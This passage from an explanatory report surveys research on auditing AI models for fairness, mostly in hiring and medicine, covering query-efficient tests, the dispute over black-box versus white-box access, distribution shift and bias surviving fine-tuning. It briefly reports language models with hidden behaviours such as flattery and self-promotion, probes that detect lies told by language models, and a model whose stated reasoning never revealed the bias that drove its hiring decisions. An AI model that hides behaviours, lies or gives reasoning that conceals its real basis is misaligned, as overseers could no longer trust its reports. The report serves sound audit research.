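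But the mistakes are unlikely to be random. The method tends to misclassify Black applicants who live in mostly white neighbourhoods, and these applicants may differ from others in income or schooling. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 Black applicants live in such neighbourhoods and the model selects 125 of them, but only 175 of the remaining 700. If the method counts the 300 as white, along with 1,000 white applicants, the measured selection rates are 25% for Black applicants and about 40% for white applicants, a gap of about 15 points instead of 10. Weighting each applicant by the estimated probabilities, instead of assigning everyone to one group, does not generally remove this bias. An auditor therefore needs a sample with self-reported race even to know whether the measured gap is too large or too small.

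Sex is easier to infer, because first names often reveal it, while characteristics such as disability are close to impossible to infer. A builder without recorded attributes has the same difficulty. The employer may even be better placed to infer them than the provider, since it holds names and addresses that the provider might never receive.

### When only selected people have outcomes

Outcomes for hired applicants alone are not enough to determine whether a model satisfies equalized odds. Suppose an employer had hired everyone the model selected in the two cases of the earlier table. In Case A, 80% of the women and 90% of the men it hired would be qualified, compared with 83% and 88% in Case B. Judged by these figures, the model looks less fair in Case A, even though it satisfies equalized odds only in that case. The true positive rates also depend on how many qualified people the model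 rejected, which the employer never sees. The model rejected 160 qualified women and 240 qualified men in Case A, and 250 qualified women and 150 qualified men in Case B.

Before deployment, outcomes are available only for people who were already selected, usually by managers. If those managers hired only outstanding women, the qualified women in the records are stronger than qualified women in general, and a model will probably look better at recognising qualified women than it is.

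Auditors can correct for the earlier selection if it was partly random. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) give people more weight the less likely they were to enter the data. For example, if an employer hired a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise have rejected, each person hired this way would count as 20 people. The correction requires that everyone had a known, nonzero chance of entering the data. Large weights can also require much more data, since the bound on the number of observations grows roughly with the square of the largest weight. Few employers hire rejected applicants at random, so in practice the method mostly shows what data an employer would have to collect, and builders usually lack these data too.

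### Using fewer queries

Sometimes the auditor has enough applicants but can submit only some of them, because the provider charges for queries or caps them. The simplest way to get more precise estimates from a limited number of queries is to stop sampling at random. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) examines splitting queries equally between groups. With 2,000 random queries and a group that makes up 5% of applicants, the interval around the gap in selection rates is about ±10 percentage points when those rates are near 50%. With 1,000 queries for the small group and 1,000 for everyone else, it is about ±4.4. The paper also reports that audits of different attributes generally benefit from sharing answers, so that a query used to test for sex bias also counts towards the test for race. However, planning the queries jointly in advance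 sometimes made the estimates worse as the number of attributes grew.

Another saving comes from stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient. An auditor who runs an ordinary test after each new batch of queries, and stops at the first significant result, will raise far more false alarms than the nominal 5%. Chugg and colleagues solve this by treating the audit as a series of bets:

1. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and draws one woman and one man at random.
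2. Before seeing the model's decisions, the auditor stakes part of the money on the model favouring the man. With a stake of 20%, the money grows by a fifth if the model selects only the man, shrinks by a fifth if it selects only the woman, and otherwise stays the same.
3. The auditor repeats this with new pairs and declares the model unfair if the money ever reaches $20.

If the model selects both groups at the same rate, the bets break even on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the total after every pair without raising the false alarm rate. With selection rates of 30% and 40%, a constant 20% stake reaches $20 after about 275 pairs. A real auditor doesn't know the best stake, so the method sets each one from the results so far, which takes longer. In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, betting almost always detected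 unfairness sooner than ordinary tests with the same false alarm rate.

The method can allow for a tolerated gap ε, and the bound on the expected number of pairs then grows roughly with 1/(Δ − ε)², where Δ is the true gap. Gaps just over ε therefore still take many pairs to detect. Betting can show that a model is unfair but never that it is fair, which is a larger drawback before deployment. If the money doesn't grow, the gap may be acceptable or the audit may have been too short.

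*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a sequential test that can pass a model as well as fail it, though without a proven error rate. The paper applies the test to models that predict income, with a tolerance of 5 points and a limit of 4,000 queries. Auditing a model with a demographic parity gap of 17 points took about 190 queries on average, and auditing one with a gap of 9 points took about 2,350. A quarter of the audits of the second model ended without a verdict. For equal opportunity, which compares only people with a positive true outcome, 80% of the audits of a model with a 7.5-point gap were inconclusive. Seeing the model's scores sometimes reduced the number of queries.

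*Active* auditing can reduce the number of queries further, because the auditor chooses each query based on earlier answers. Suppose the auditor knows a model selects everyone above some cut-off on a test with a thousand possible scores. Ten queries are enough to find the cut-off, since each one halves the remaining range, and the auditor can then count how many women and men score above it. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) extends this idea to other types of model. The auditor tracks all models of a known type that fit the answers so far, and stops when these models have nearly the same demographic parity gap.

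Random sampling needs about 1/ε² queries to estimate the gap to within ε. For linear models with d features, where the features are normally distributed in each group, Yan and Zhang's method needs roughly d queries if d is smaller than 1/ε². With 20 features and a permitted error of 1 percentage point, that means about 20 queries instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For sufficiently complex types of model, they proved that no method does much better than random sampling. They also assume that the auditor already knows how the features are distributed in each group, which in practice requires a large sample of people whose groups are known. Active auditing therefore helps when queries are limited, but does little for an employer that has too few applicants.

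*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents an active method for language models, where the auditor cannot list the candidates. The auditor instead trains two small stand-in models that agree with the scores observed so far, one with the largest possible disparity and one with the smallest, and next queries the texts on which they disagree most. Disparity here is the difference between groups in AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

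To estimate this difference to within 0.02, the method needed 144 queries on a hate speech model that the researchers had deliberately made very biased, while random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. On a more realistic task, in which GPT-4.1-mini inferred occupations from short biographies, the method needed 340 queries and random sampling 1,748. At a looser precision of 0.05, they needed only 148 and 212. The true disparity in the second task was between about 0.02 and 0.045, so even the stricter estimate could be off by nearly as much as the disparity itself. The method also requires true labels and group membership for the whole pool of about 50,000 texts. Because the stand-ins differ so much from a large commercial model, Hartmann and colleagues warn against treating the resulting intervals as guarantees.

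*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a method for more than two groups, in which each query contains one person from each group. The provider returns only the differences between the model's decisions, and the auditor learns to predict these differences without reconstructing the model. The number of queries needed depends on how complex the possible patterns of differences are. If this complexity has no limit, choosing queries actively does not reduce that number. The auditor also needs a pool of people whose groups are known, and the provider must agree to answer in this form.

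On three public datasets with two to four groups, 1,000 of these queries generally gave a more accurate estimate than direct sampling or an attempt to reconstruct the model, although reconstruction was essentially exact when it succeeded. With four groups, 1,000 queries involve 4,000 decisions, so counting queries overstates the saving. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the estimate was within about 0.002 percentage points of the gap in the available records. But those records are a sample of several thousand people, so the gap among defendants in general remains uncertain by about 2 points, however well the auditor chooses the queries.

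## Experiments on how much model access improves an audit

An auditor who can't get more applicants or more queries may still be able to ask the provider for more access to the model. Researchers and professional auditors disagree about how much that would help, and most of the relevant experiments are from 2026.

### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues give five reasons why black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit:

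- A model has far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so auditors pick test cases by rules of thumb and miss unusual failures.
- They cannot study the parts of a system separately, such as a filter that screens the model's outputs.
- Their results depend on the inputs they happened to choose, and a model can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning is still biased.
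- Explanations built from outputs alone often misidentify what caused a decision.
- A list of failures gives little guidance on fixing them. The developer can train the model on the failed cases, but this may leave the underlying problem in place.

White-box access would let auditors search for failures more efficiently, because they could calculate how small changes to an input affect the output. It could also provide evidence that a failure is absent, which a limited number of queries cannot do without further assumptions. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If nobody can tell from the model's internal activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against tailoring than any set of sample conversations. The same argument would apply to a CV model and an applicant's sex. But finding that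 the model encodes an applicant's sex would not prove that it uses this information in the decision.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have outside-the-box access, which means access to materials beyond the model itself. Code and documentation save auditors time, and training data help them trace a problem to its source. Auditors can also use the provider's own test results to see what is still untested. Casper and colleagues expect developers who must document their choices to take fewer risks. They suggest preventing leaks by having auditors work at the provider's offices or run white-box tests through an interface that does not let them copy the weights. They also warn that a weak audit can do harm by creating unwarranted trust in the system.

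Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, rejects all five points in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She agrees that black-box auditors cannot study components separately or say much about repairs, but does not consider this a flaw. In her view, an auditor decides whether something is going wrong, and the engineers who fix it work out where. An auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest, because they would gain from finding problems. She thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense. As an auditor, she is not concerned about biased reasoning if the system consistently passes a well-designed set of discrimination tests.

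O'Neil also denies that black-box auditors have to rely on rules of thumb. Her firm uses all the historical data it can get on how a system treated real people, and does not invent inputs. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* found that synthetic datasets tend to hide disparities, which supports this preference. Her post does not discuss training data or design documents directly, but by her reasoning they would mainly help the engineers. Her audits do need records of past decisions, which a bare query interface does not supply, so she gets them from companies or through regulators.

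Before deployment, an employer has no such records of its own. It can run the model on old applications or ask the provider for results from other clients, but it can't yet observe how its recruiters will act on the recommendations. This matters because the same model can do more harm in one setting than in another, which Frazier and O'Neil (2026) discuss at more length on the podcast *Scaling Laws*.

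Cen and Alur take a position between these two. They consider black-box access the necessary minimum, because only the trained model shows how the system will actually behave. Black-box tests also expose fewer trade secrets than other forms of access, and an auditor can reuse them when the provider changes the model's design. (They assume that the provider answers with the model it will actually supply, which an auditor has to confirm separately.)

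Cen and Alur propose that an auditor first state the hypothesis, the error rate it will tolerate, and its assumptions about how the model produced the evidence. The auditor can then work out what evidence would be enough, and whether the audit needs more than the model's decisions. Decisions may be enough for the selection rates in Local Law 144, but an audit of whether a model has really "unlearned" somebody's data may require knowledge of how the model works.

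Cen and Alur think auditors can use outside-the-box access to learn what developers intended and whether they took care. Their example is Facebook's news feed, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. This amplified emotional content, and the company's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have led the company to justify the weighting or drop it.

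All three accept that outputs reveal little about causes, but they disagree mainly over whether good results on output tests are enough to clear a model. O'Neil's answer depends on the word "consistently", and a check before deployment can't establish consistency over time. If a CV model has learned a biased rule that didn't affect last year's applicants, it could pass the check and then produce a gap when the applicants change. The case for looking inside the model is therefore somewhat stronger before deployment than in the audits of working systems that O'Neil describes.

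### Varying access, queries and computing capacity together

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared the value of more model access with the value of other resources. They trained 1,650 small neural networks to make yes-or-no decisions, each on 5,000 examples from its own randomly generated population. To get a wide range of demographic parity gaps, they penalised the gap during training for some models and rewarded it for others.

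The auditor in this experiment was another neural network, called a probe. It received a batch of queries, half from each group, along with the audited model's responses, and produced an estimate of the gap. The researchers trained it on 1,155 of the models, whose gaps they had measured on 10,000 simulated people, and tested it on 253 models that it had not seen. They then varied three resources:

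| Resource | Range tested | Reduction in the average error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Access | From decisions alone to scores and all three hidden layers | 1 to 3 percentage points |
| Queries | 4 to 100 | 4 to 10 points, for probes with at least 10,000 parameters |
| Computing capacity | Probes with 500 to 200,000 parameters | 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries |

Hidden layers are the intermediate steps of a network's calculation. They added little because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. Two models that make the same decision on every applicant have the same gap, whatever happens inside them. Most of the auditor's uncertainty comes from seeing only a few applicants. Suppose a model selects half of each group, so the true gap is zero. An auditor who simply compares the selection rates of two women and two men will be wrong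 by 37.5 percentage points on average. With 50 women and 50 men, the average error is about 8 points. (More queries helped the probe less than this, presumably because it had already learned from the training models what size of gap to expect.)

Internal information can still help indirectly. A score just above the cut-off suggests that the model would reject some similar applicants outside the sample. In the experiment, access helped mainly when the auditor had many queries but a small probe. With only 4 or 10 queries, access reduced the error by 1 to 2 points at every probe size. With 100 queries and a large probe, decisions alone gave a fairly accurate estimate.

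The result for computing capacity is less relevant to ordinary audits, because an auditor who counts selections needs almost no computing power. The probe needed more because it had to learn to estimate a gap from long lists of inputs and of distances between responses. With 100 queries, the smallest probes had only one unit in each layer, so part of the gain from extra capacity comes from this design.

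The setting was also much simpler than hiring. Each model had five input features, one of which was the protected attribute, and the auditor knew its value for every query. A CV, by contrast, contains many words that could hint at an applicant's sex. The experiment covered only the demographic parity gap and used randomly drawn queries. The deepest access tested was to the hidden layers, so the results do not show what an auditor would gain from weights, training data or documents. Goyal and colleagues compared the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, which makes differences of one percentage point hard to interpret.

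Internals mattered much more in their separate test of whether a provider's reported answers were real, where a probe given only the model's decisions did no better than guessing. A third experiment tested whether probes could detect lies told by four language models. Access to the first hidden layer raised the probability of ranking a lie above an honest reply by 13 percentage points on average, and each further layer added 1 point or less. With full access and the most data, the probes ranked lies above honest replies 99% of the time for the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 67% of the time for other kinds. For some kinds of lie, more access made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that internal data let a probe fit too closely to the cases it was trained on.

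### Adding scores to decisions

Many providers could supply scores without revealing anything else about the model. Pitsiorlas and colleagues, whose sequential test can pass or fail a model, compared audits using three levels of output: decisions alone, the probability behind each decision, and the *logit*, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. Logits preserve differences that probabilities compress. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 look nearly the same, but their logits are about 4.6 and 6.9.

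The audited models were the income predictors mentioned earlier, trained on two census datasets, ACS and Adult, with a 5-point limit on the gap between men and women. For demographic parity, the average number of queries before the audit stopped was:

| Audited model | True gap | Decisions | Probabilities | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, fully trained | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| ACS, briefly trained | 8.9 points | 2,412 | 2,406 | 691 |
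| Adult, fully trained | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| Adult, briefly trained | 17.1 points | 215 | 114 | 75 |

Access to logits reduced the number of queries by more than half in every case. Access to probabilities roughly halved it on Adult but made no clear difference on ACS, where the count varied so much between the 20 repeated audits that a difference of 200 queries could easily be chance.

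Results for equal opportunity were less consistent. On the two ACS models, which met the limit, access to probabilities reduced the average number of queries from 2,711 to 1,060 for one model and from 1,257 to 550 for the other, but audits with logits often ended without a verdict. On the two Adult models, which had gaps of about 8 points, most audits were inconclusive at every level of access.

Some of the saving may come from testing a different quantity. An auditor given decisions compares selection rates, but one given probabilities or logits compares average scores, which can be equal even when selection rates differ. Suppose a CV model selects everyone who scores above 0.5. If every woman scores 0.45, while half of the men score 0.6 and the other half 0.3, both groups average 0.45, but the model selects half of the men and none of the women. Pitsiorlas and colleagues call comparisons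 of average scores proxy audits for this reason. The auditor also has to choose a separate tolerance for logits, because no single difference in logits corresponds to a difference of 5 percentage points in selection rates.

Detailed error rates are reported only for audits that used the model's decisions. In 120 such audits of models that broke the limit, the test never passed a model, although it often reached no verdict. It wrongly failed one of the two compliant models in 2 of 20 audits and never failed the other. An auditor who used every available query (up to 4,000) and then compared the rates once was right in at least 95% of cases.

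There are no matching error rates for probabilities and logits, and all four models in the table broke the limit, so the faster verdicts are not evidence that a logit audit would pass a fair model. The inconclusive logit audits of the compliant ACS models are a reason to doubt that it would. An employer should still ask for scores, which also allow more accurate post-processing, but should compute the gap from decisions.

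### Searching for faults the auditor did not expect

A gap between men and women is easy to test for because the auditor knows what to count. Casper and colleagues are more concerned about failures that nobody thought to test for. Liu and Yang (2026) studied such failures in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained models on records from a stroke trial to predict death or dependency, then planted one fault in each of 24 copies. In a third of the copies, the fault lowered the predicted risk for a subgroup of 6 to 13% of patients, defined by two or three characteristics such as age and particular symptoms. For a patient in the subgroup, a predicted risk of 50% became 27%.

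The auditor was the language model GPT-6 Astra, which could run code and query the audited model freely but did not know that any faults had been planted. It found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits. A conventional search program found all 24 planted faults, though Liu and Yang wrote it knowing what kinds of fault to look for. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of those that could be checked failed a test against the model's average behaviour. Most of the reports that failed described something present in the model but too small to count.

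Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two neural networks without planted faults. With the weights, the auditor's simplified descriptions accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. This comparison did not test whether weights help an auditor find faults. Free querying also avoids the main constraint in a fairness check, which is the need for data on real patients. An auditor can invent patients to learn what a model computes, but needs real ones to learn how often a disparity arises.

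*AuditBench* (2026) tests ways of finding behaviours that researchers have hidden in language models, such as flattery or self-promotion. It also found that the most successful tools were black-box ones, which only need to prompt the model. Tools that read the model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one set of models but made little difference in another.

The best evidence for white-box access in fairness audits comes from Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They tested language models on simulated decisions about trials, credit, college admissions and medical diagnosis. They compared a word-swap test, much like a name swap, with a method that works on the model's activations:

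1. Use a separate set of texts to find the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to gender.
2. Remove explicit mentions of gender from the application.
3. Cancel whatever the model has still inferred about gender, then push the activations towards "female" or "male" by set amounts.
4. Measure how much the decision changes.

This method consistently showed that decisions depended substantially on protected attributes, even when the word-swap test found little or no bias. This is probably because a model can infer gender from details that the word swap leaves unchanged, such as an occupation. Cyberey and colleagues then changed the inputs differently and found bias that the word-swap test had missed. Looking inside the model therefore revealed a real problem, but a better-designed black-box test could have revealed it too.

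Their result is a reason not to rely on name swaps alone. It challenges O'Neil's approach less, because comparing selection rates among real women and men includes the effect of every such clue, even those the auditor doesn't know about. Pushing the activations may also create combinations that no real applicant would produce, so the employer can't infer the size of the gap from a large change in the decision alone.

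### Finding the cause and removing the gap

An auditor who changes one input at a time can learn what a model responds to, as in the lending scenarios of Hardt and colleagues, but not why it learned to respond that way. Suppose the CV model marks down applicants who list a women's sports club. Past managers may have done the same, or the training data may have contained too few of these applicants for the model to learn how well they perform. Either cause could lead to the same decisions, but the first calls for different labels and the second for more data. Inspecting the weights might not reveal the cause either, so the auditor would need the training records.

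White-box access offers a remedy that can work even when the cause of the bias is unknown. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested open-source language models on hiring decisions with real CVs. When the prompt included realistic details, such as the company's name, the models favoured some groups even after instructions to avoid bias. They also inferred race from applicants' colleges and came to favour candidates from historically Black institutions. In the harder tests, the bias reached 7.6% despite the instructions. Editing the models' internal representations of race and gender typically reduced it to below 2.5%. The edit also affected scores on a general-knowledge test, most for Gemma-3.

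An employer could apply this method without the original training data if it has the model's weights, but not if it can reach the model only through a vendor's website.

The experiments therefore support O'Neil on detecting a gap. An auditor with enough applicants whose groups are known can measure one from decisions alone, and deeper access improves the estimate only slightly. The experiments support Casper and colleagues on removing a gap, since editing a model's internals worked where instructions had failed. They provide much less evidence about where a gap comes from, because none of them measured what an auditor gains from training data or design documents.

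## Experiments on whether a test result carries over to actual use

A pre-deployment fairness check measures how a model treats the people in the test. After deployment, the employer may receive different applicants or use the model differently, and the provider may replace the model. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the population used to train or test a model and the population the model is applied to.

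### How a change in applicants changes the gap

Suppose the provider tests its CV model on applicants of whom half are qualified, among both women and men. The model selects 60% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants, regardless of sex, so it satisfies both equalized odds and demographic parity. Among the employer's applicants, 40% of women and 60% of men are qualified, as in Case A of the earlier table. The model treats each type of applicant exactly as before:

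| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's test | 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35% | 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35% | 1.00 |
| Employer's applicants | 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30% | 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40% | 0.75 |

The model now fails the four-fifths rule, although it still satisfies equalized odds. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove a general version of this in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. If only the share of qualified people in each group changes, equalized odds carries over exactly. A model that is better than guessing can keep demographic parity only if the shares change in a particular proportion. In this example, they would have to change by the same number of percentage points for women and men.

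Under the same assumption, an employer can estimate what share of its applicants are qualified before it hires anyone. Suppose the provider reports that the model selects 60% of qualified women and 10% of unqualified women. If the model selects 30% of the employer's female applicants, then (30 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 40% of those applicants must be qualified. The provider's test results, a form of outside-the-box access, partly replace the missing outcomes.

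But the assumption can easily fail, because it requires qualified women at this employer to resemble qualified women in the provider's test. Suppose the model selects 80% of qualified applicants with an unbroken work history and 40% of those with a career break, regardless of sex. If a quarter of the qualified applicants of each sex in the provider's test have had a break, the true positive rate is 70% for both. If three-quarters of the qualified women who apply to this employer have had one, their rate is 50%, and the model no longer satisfies equalized odds.

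Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor generally has unequal error rates when groups differ in this way. They suggest also comparing groups after weighting them to have the same mix of cases. In the example, this would remove the gap between 50% and 70%, because the model treats women and men with the same work history alike. The employer would still have to decide whether it is fair to mark down career breaks when mostly women have them.

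This weighting requires data on applicants but no access to the model's internals. However, Pfohl and colleagues warn that if the data come from a biased selection process, both kinds of comparison may be invalid without assumptions about how the selection worked. The provider is more likely than the buyer to know how it worked, so the buyer has reason to ask how the provider collected its data.

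### Medical models at new hospitals

Most of the experiments on real shifts come from medicine. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 12,024 US cases to recognise skin conditions. On other US cases, its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points.

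They then tested what had changed in the data and found differences in patients' ages, in how common some conditions were at a given age and sex, and in the images themselves. This analysis required the original data as well as the Colombian sample, but the Colombian sample alone was enough to measure the gap. Access to the training data therefore helped explain the failure more than predict it.

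A fairness correction made by the builder failed to carry over to a new setting in a second experiment by Schrouff and colleagues, on predicting long stays in intensive care. They adjusted the model's outputs to equalize error rates across age groups in general intensive care units, which almost eliminated the gap there. In specialised cardiac units, the same adjustment increased the equalized odds gap from 5 points to 16. A buyer should therefore be wary of a correction that the provider tuned on data from a different population.

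Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this on a larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training and several methods meant to improve fairness or robustness. Some of these methods closed large fairness gaps in Boston with little loss of accuracy. They then tested the models on X-rays from other parts of the United States and from Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over consistently. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and protected attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more the relationship was positive but weak.

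In one example, a model trained at Stanford wrongly classified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston data, this error rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points between them.

Information from inside the models did help predict fairness at new sites. Yang and colleagues measured how well a simple classifier could infer a patient's age, sex or race from each model's last internal layer. Across 42 settings, choosing the model that encoded the least of this information led to smaller fairness gaps at the new sites, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻⁹⁴, overstate the evidence because they compare 1,000 resamplings of the same 42 settings. A model's internals may therefore help predict its gap after a shift, even though they add little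 to an estimate of its current gap. But the method requires many versions of a model to compare, and only a builder can produce these, not a buyer of one finished model.

More recent work suggests that some biases persist across sites. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, a ready-made chest X-ray model trained on images and their written reports. Without further training, the model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and these disparities remained on external datasets. They were also larger than those of three radiologists who read the same images. On Spanish data, the gap between men and women exceeded 5 points for 31 of 48 findings, although some of these estimates are based on little more than 100 images.

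Many builders don't test their models on outside data or check them for fairness. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies, of which 27 tested a model on data from an outside centre and 11 audited fairness. Five of the 11 audits found accuracy gaps of more than 5 points.

Instead of testing a model at every new site, one can bound the worst case. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) presents a method for calculating the largest fairness gap in any population within a chosen statistical distance of the tested one. The method assumes that the recorded outcomes and group labels are correct. An employer using it to guard against future shifts would also have to guess how much its next applicants might differ from the current ones.

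Builders and buyers both face distribution shift. An employer that trained a model on its own applicants would start with a closer match between training data and applicants than one that bought a model trained on other companies' applicants. Either match can worsen over time. Amsterdam controlled the training of its welfare fraud model and still found new bias when it piloted the model. A buyer can remove much of its initial disadvantage by running the fairness check on its own recent applicants.

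### Biases that survive fine-tuning

Some deployers adapt a third-party model before using it. The provider *pretrains* a general model on a very large dataset, and the deployer then *fine-tunes* it by training it further on a smaller dataset of its own. The deployer controls only the fine-tuning dataset.

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple linear model to explain how a bias can survive fine-tuning. Each training example changes the model's weights only for features that appear in that example. If pretraining has taught a CV-screening model to mark down applicants who list a women's rugby club, and none of the employer's 3,000 past CVs mentions one, fine-tuning on those CVs leaves that weight unchanged. A test on similar CVs would also miss the bias, which would first appear when an applicant listed such a club.

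To test this in image models, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in a pretraining dataset. After fine-tuning on images without squares, the models still made more mistakes when a square was present. The effect was weaker when fine-tuning could change the whole network than when it could change only the last layer. They then put squares on random images in the fine-tuning data, so that the square predicted nothing. This removed the bias if the whole network could change, but not if only the last layer could.

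In a similar experiment, the researchers pretrained models to judge whether faces were old or young, on data with too many older men and younger women. They then retrained the last layer on equal numbers of old women, young women, old men and young men. The models still tended to label men as old and women as young.

The paper also compares fine-tuning with training from scratch. Models pretrained on ImageNet, a standard image dataset, associated yellow circles with tennis balls. After these models were fine-tuned on a task with no tennis balls, yellow circles still affected their predictions, but they did not affect the predictions of models trained from scratch on the same task.

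Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to identify people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments. Before fine-tuning, they tried removing bias from the pretrained model, adding noise to it, or replacing it with random weights. None of this changed the final biases much. For example, even after they reduced the bias in the pretrained model, the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". Statistically, the fine-tuning data explained most of the differences in bias between occupations.

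Simple changes to the fine-tuning data didn't reduce bias much. Balancing the number of men's and women's biographies in each occupation left the pattern of bias almost unchanged. For toxic comment classification, Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned certain identity groups from the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model still classified the single word "gay" as toxic, apparently because of how people had used it in the pretraining text. Removing the comments did eliminate this pattern in models without pretraining, but they were only 67% accurate on this task, compared with 94% for the pretrained model.

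The two papers are compatible if fine-tuning data mostly determine how a model treats the features they contain, while pretraining determines how it treats the rest. Salman and colleagues' squares were absent from the fine-tuning data, whereas occupational stereotypes are common in both pretraining and fine-tuning text. If so, removing all mentions of a group from the fine-tuning data may be counterproductive, because it leaves the pretrained association in place.

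A deployer that only prompts a model, without changing its weights, has even less influence. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested which occupations four language models linked to "he" and "she". The patterns across occupations before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94, so the same occupations leaned the same way, although the average gap in the largest model fell from 22 points to 10. None of the prompts designed to reduce bias worked consistently across models and tasks.

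A deployer that fine-tunes should therefore check the final model, because a provider's fairness report on the base model may not predict how the final one behaves. The deployer should also test how the model responds to details that are rare in its own data but might be mentioned by future applicants. Training from scratch avoids inherited bias, but most employers have too little data to do it well. A company that builds on somebody else's base model has the same problem as its customers.

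### Language models in realistic hiring tests

With a language model, the result of a check can also depend on the wording of the task. Karvonen and Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash as well as the open models whose internals they edited to reduce bias. They gave each model name-swapped pairs of CVs, along with an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple prompt, the three commercial models showed almost no bias. The researchers then changed the prompt step by step:

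1. They added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture. All three models now recommended interviews for Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white applicants.
2. They asked for step-by-step reasoning before the decision, and the measured gap disappeared.
3. They added an instruction to "only accept candidates in the top 10%", and the gap returned. (For this test they replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

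Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Removing the diversity-related phrases from Meta's description made little difference.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex. The model's reasoning never mentioned either, so reading it would not have revealed the bias. Their tests left out detailed job descriptions, so a real employer's prompt might produce different results.

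Newer studies find smaller gaps on average. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on race, using more than 24,000 paired job postings for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 points. Later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants by 0.37 to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while later models favoured women or showed no gap. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), an early-stage study, found that a model gave minimal weight to gender and ethnicity. However, a model with a small average gap could still show a larger one under a particular employer's prompt.

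Test results depend on prompts in radiology as well as in hiring. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases, presenting each case with eight combinations of race and sex. Basic prompts led to ten significant differences in accuracy between groups, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning led to none. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the prompting methods. Karvonen and Marks' third step is a reason not to assume that reasoning prompts would work as well elsewhere.

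The employer has an advantage over the provider here because it can test the exact prompt, job description and settings it plans to use. The provider of a general language model can't anticipate every client's prompt, even with full control over training. An employer that trained an ordinary classifier on its own CVs would avoid this problem, because such a model has no prompt.

### Combining models that each pass

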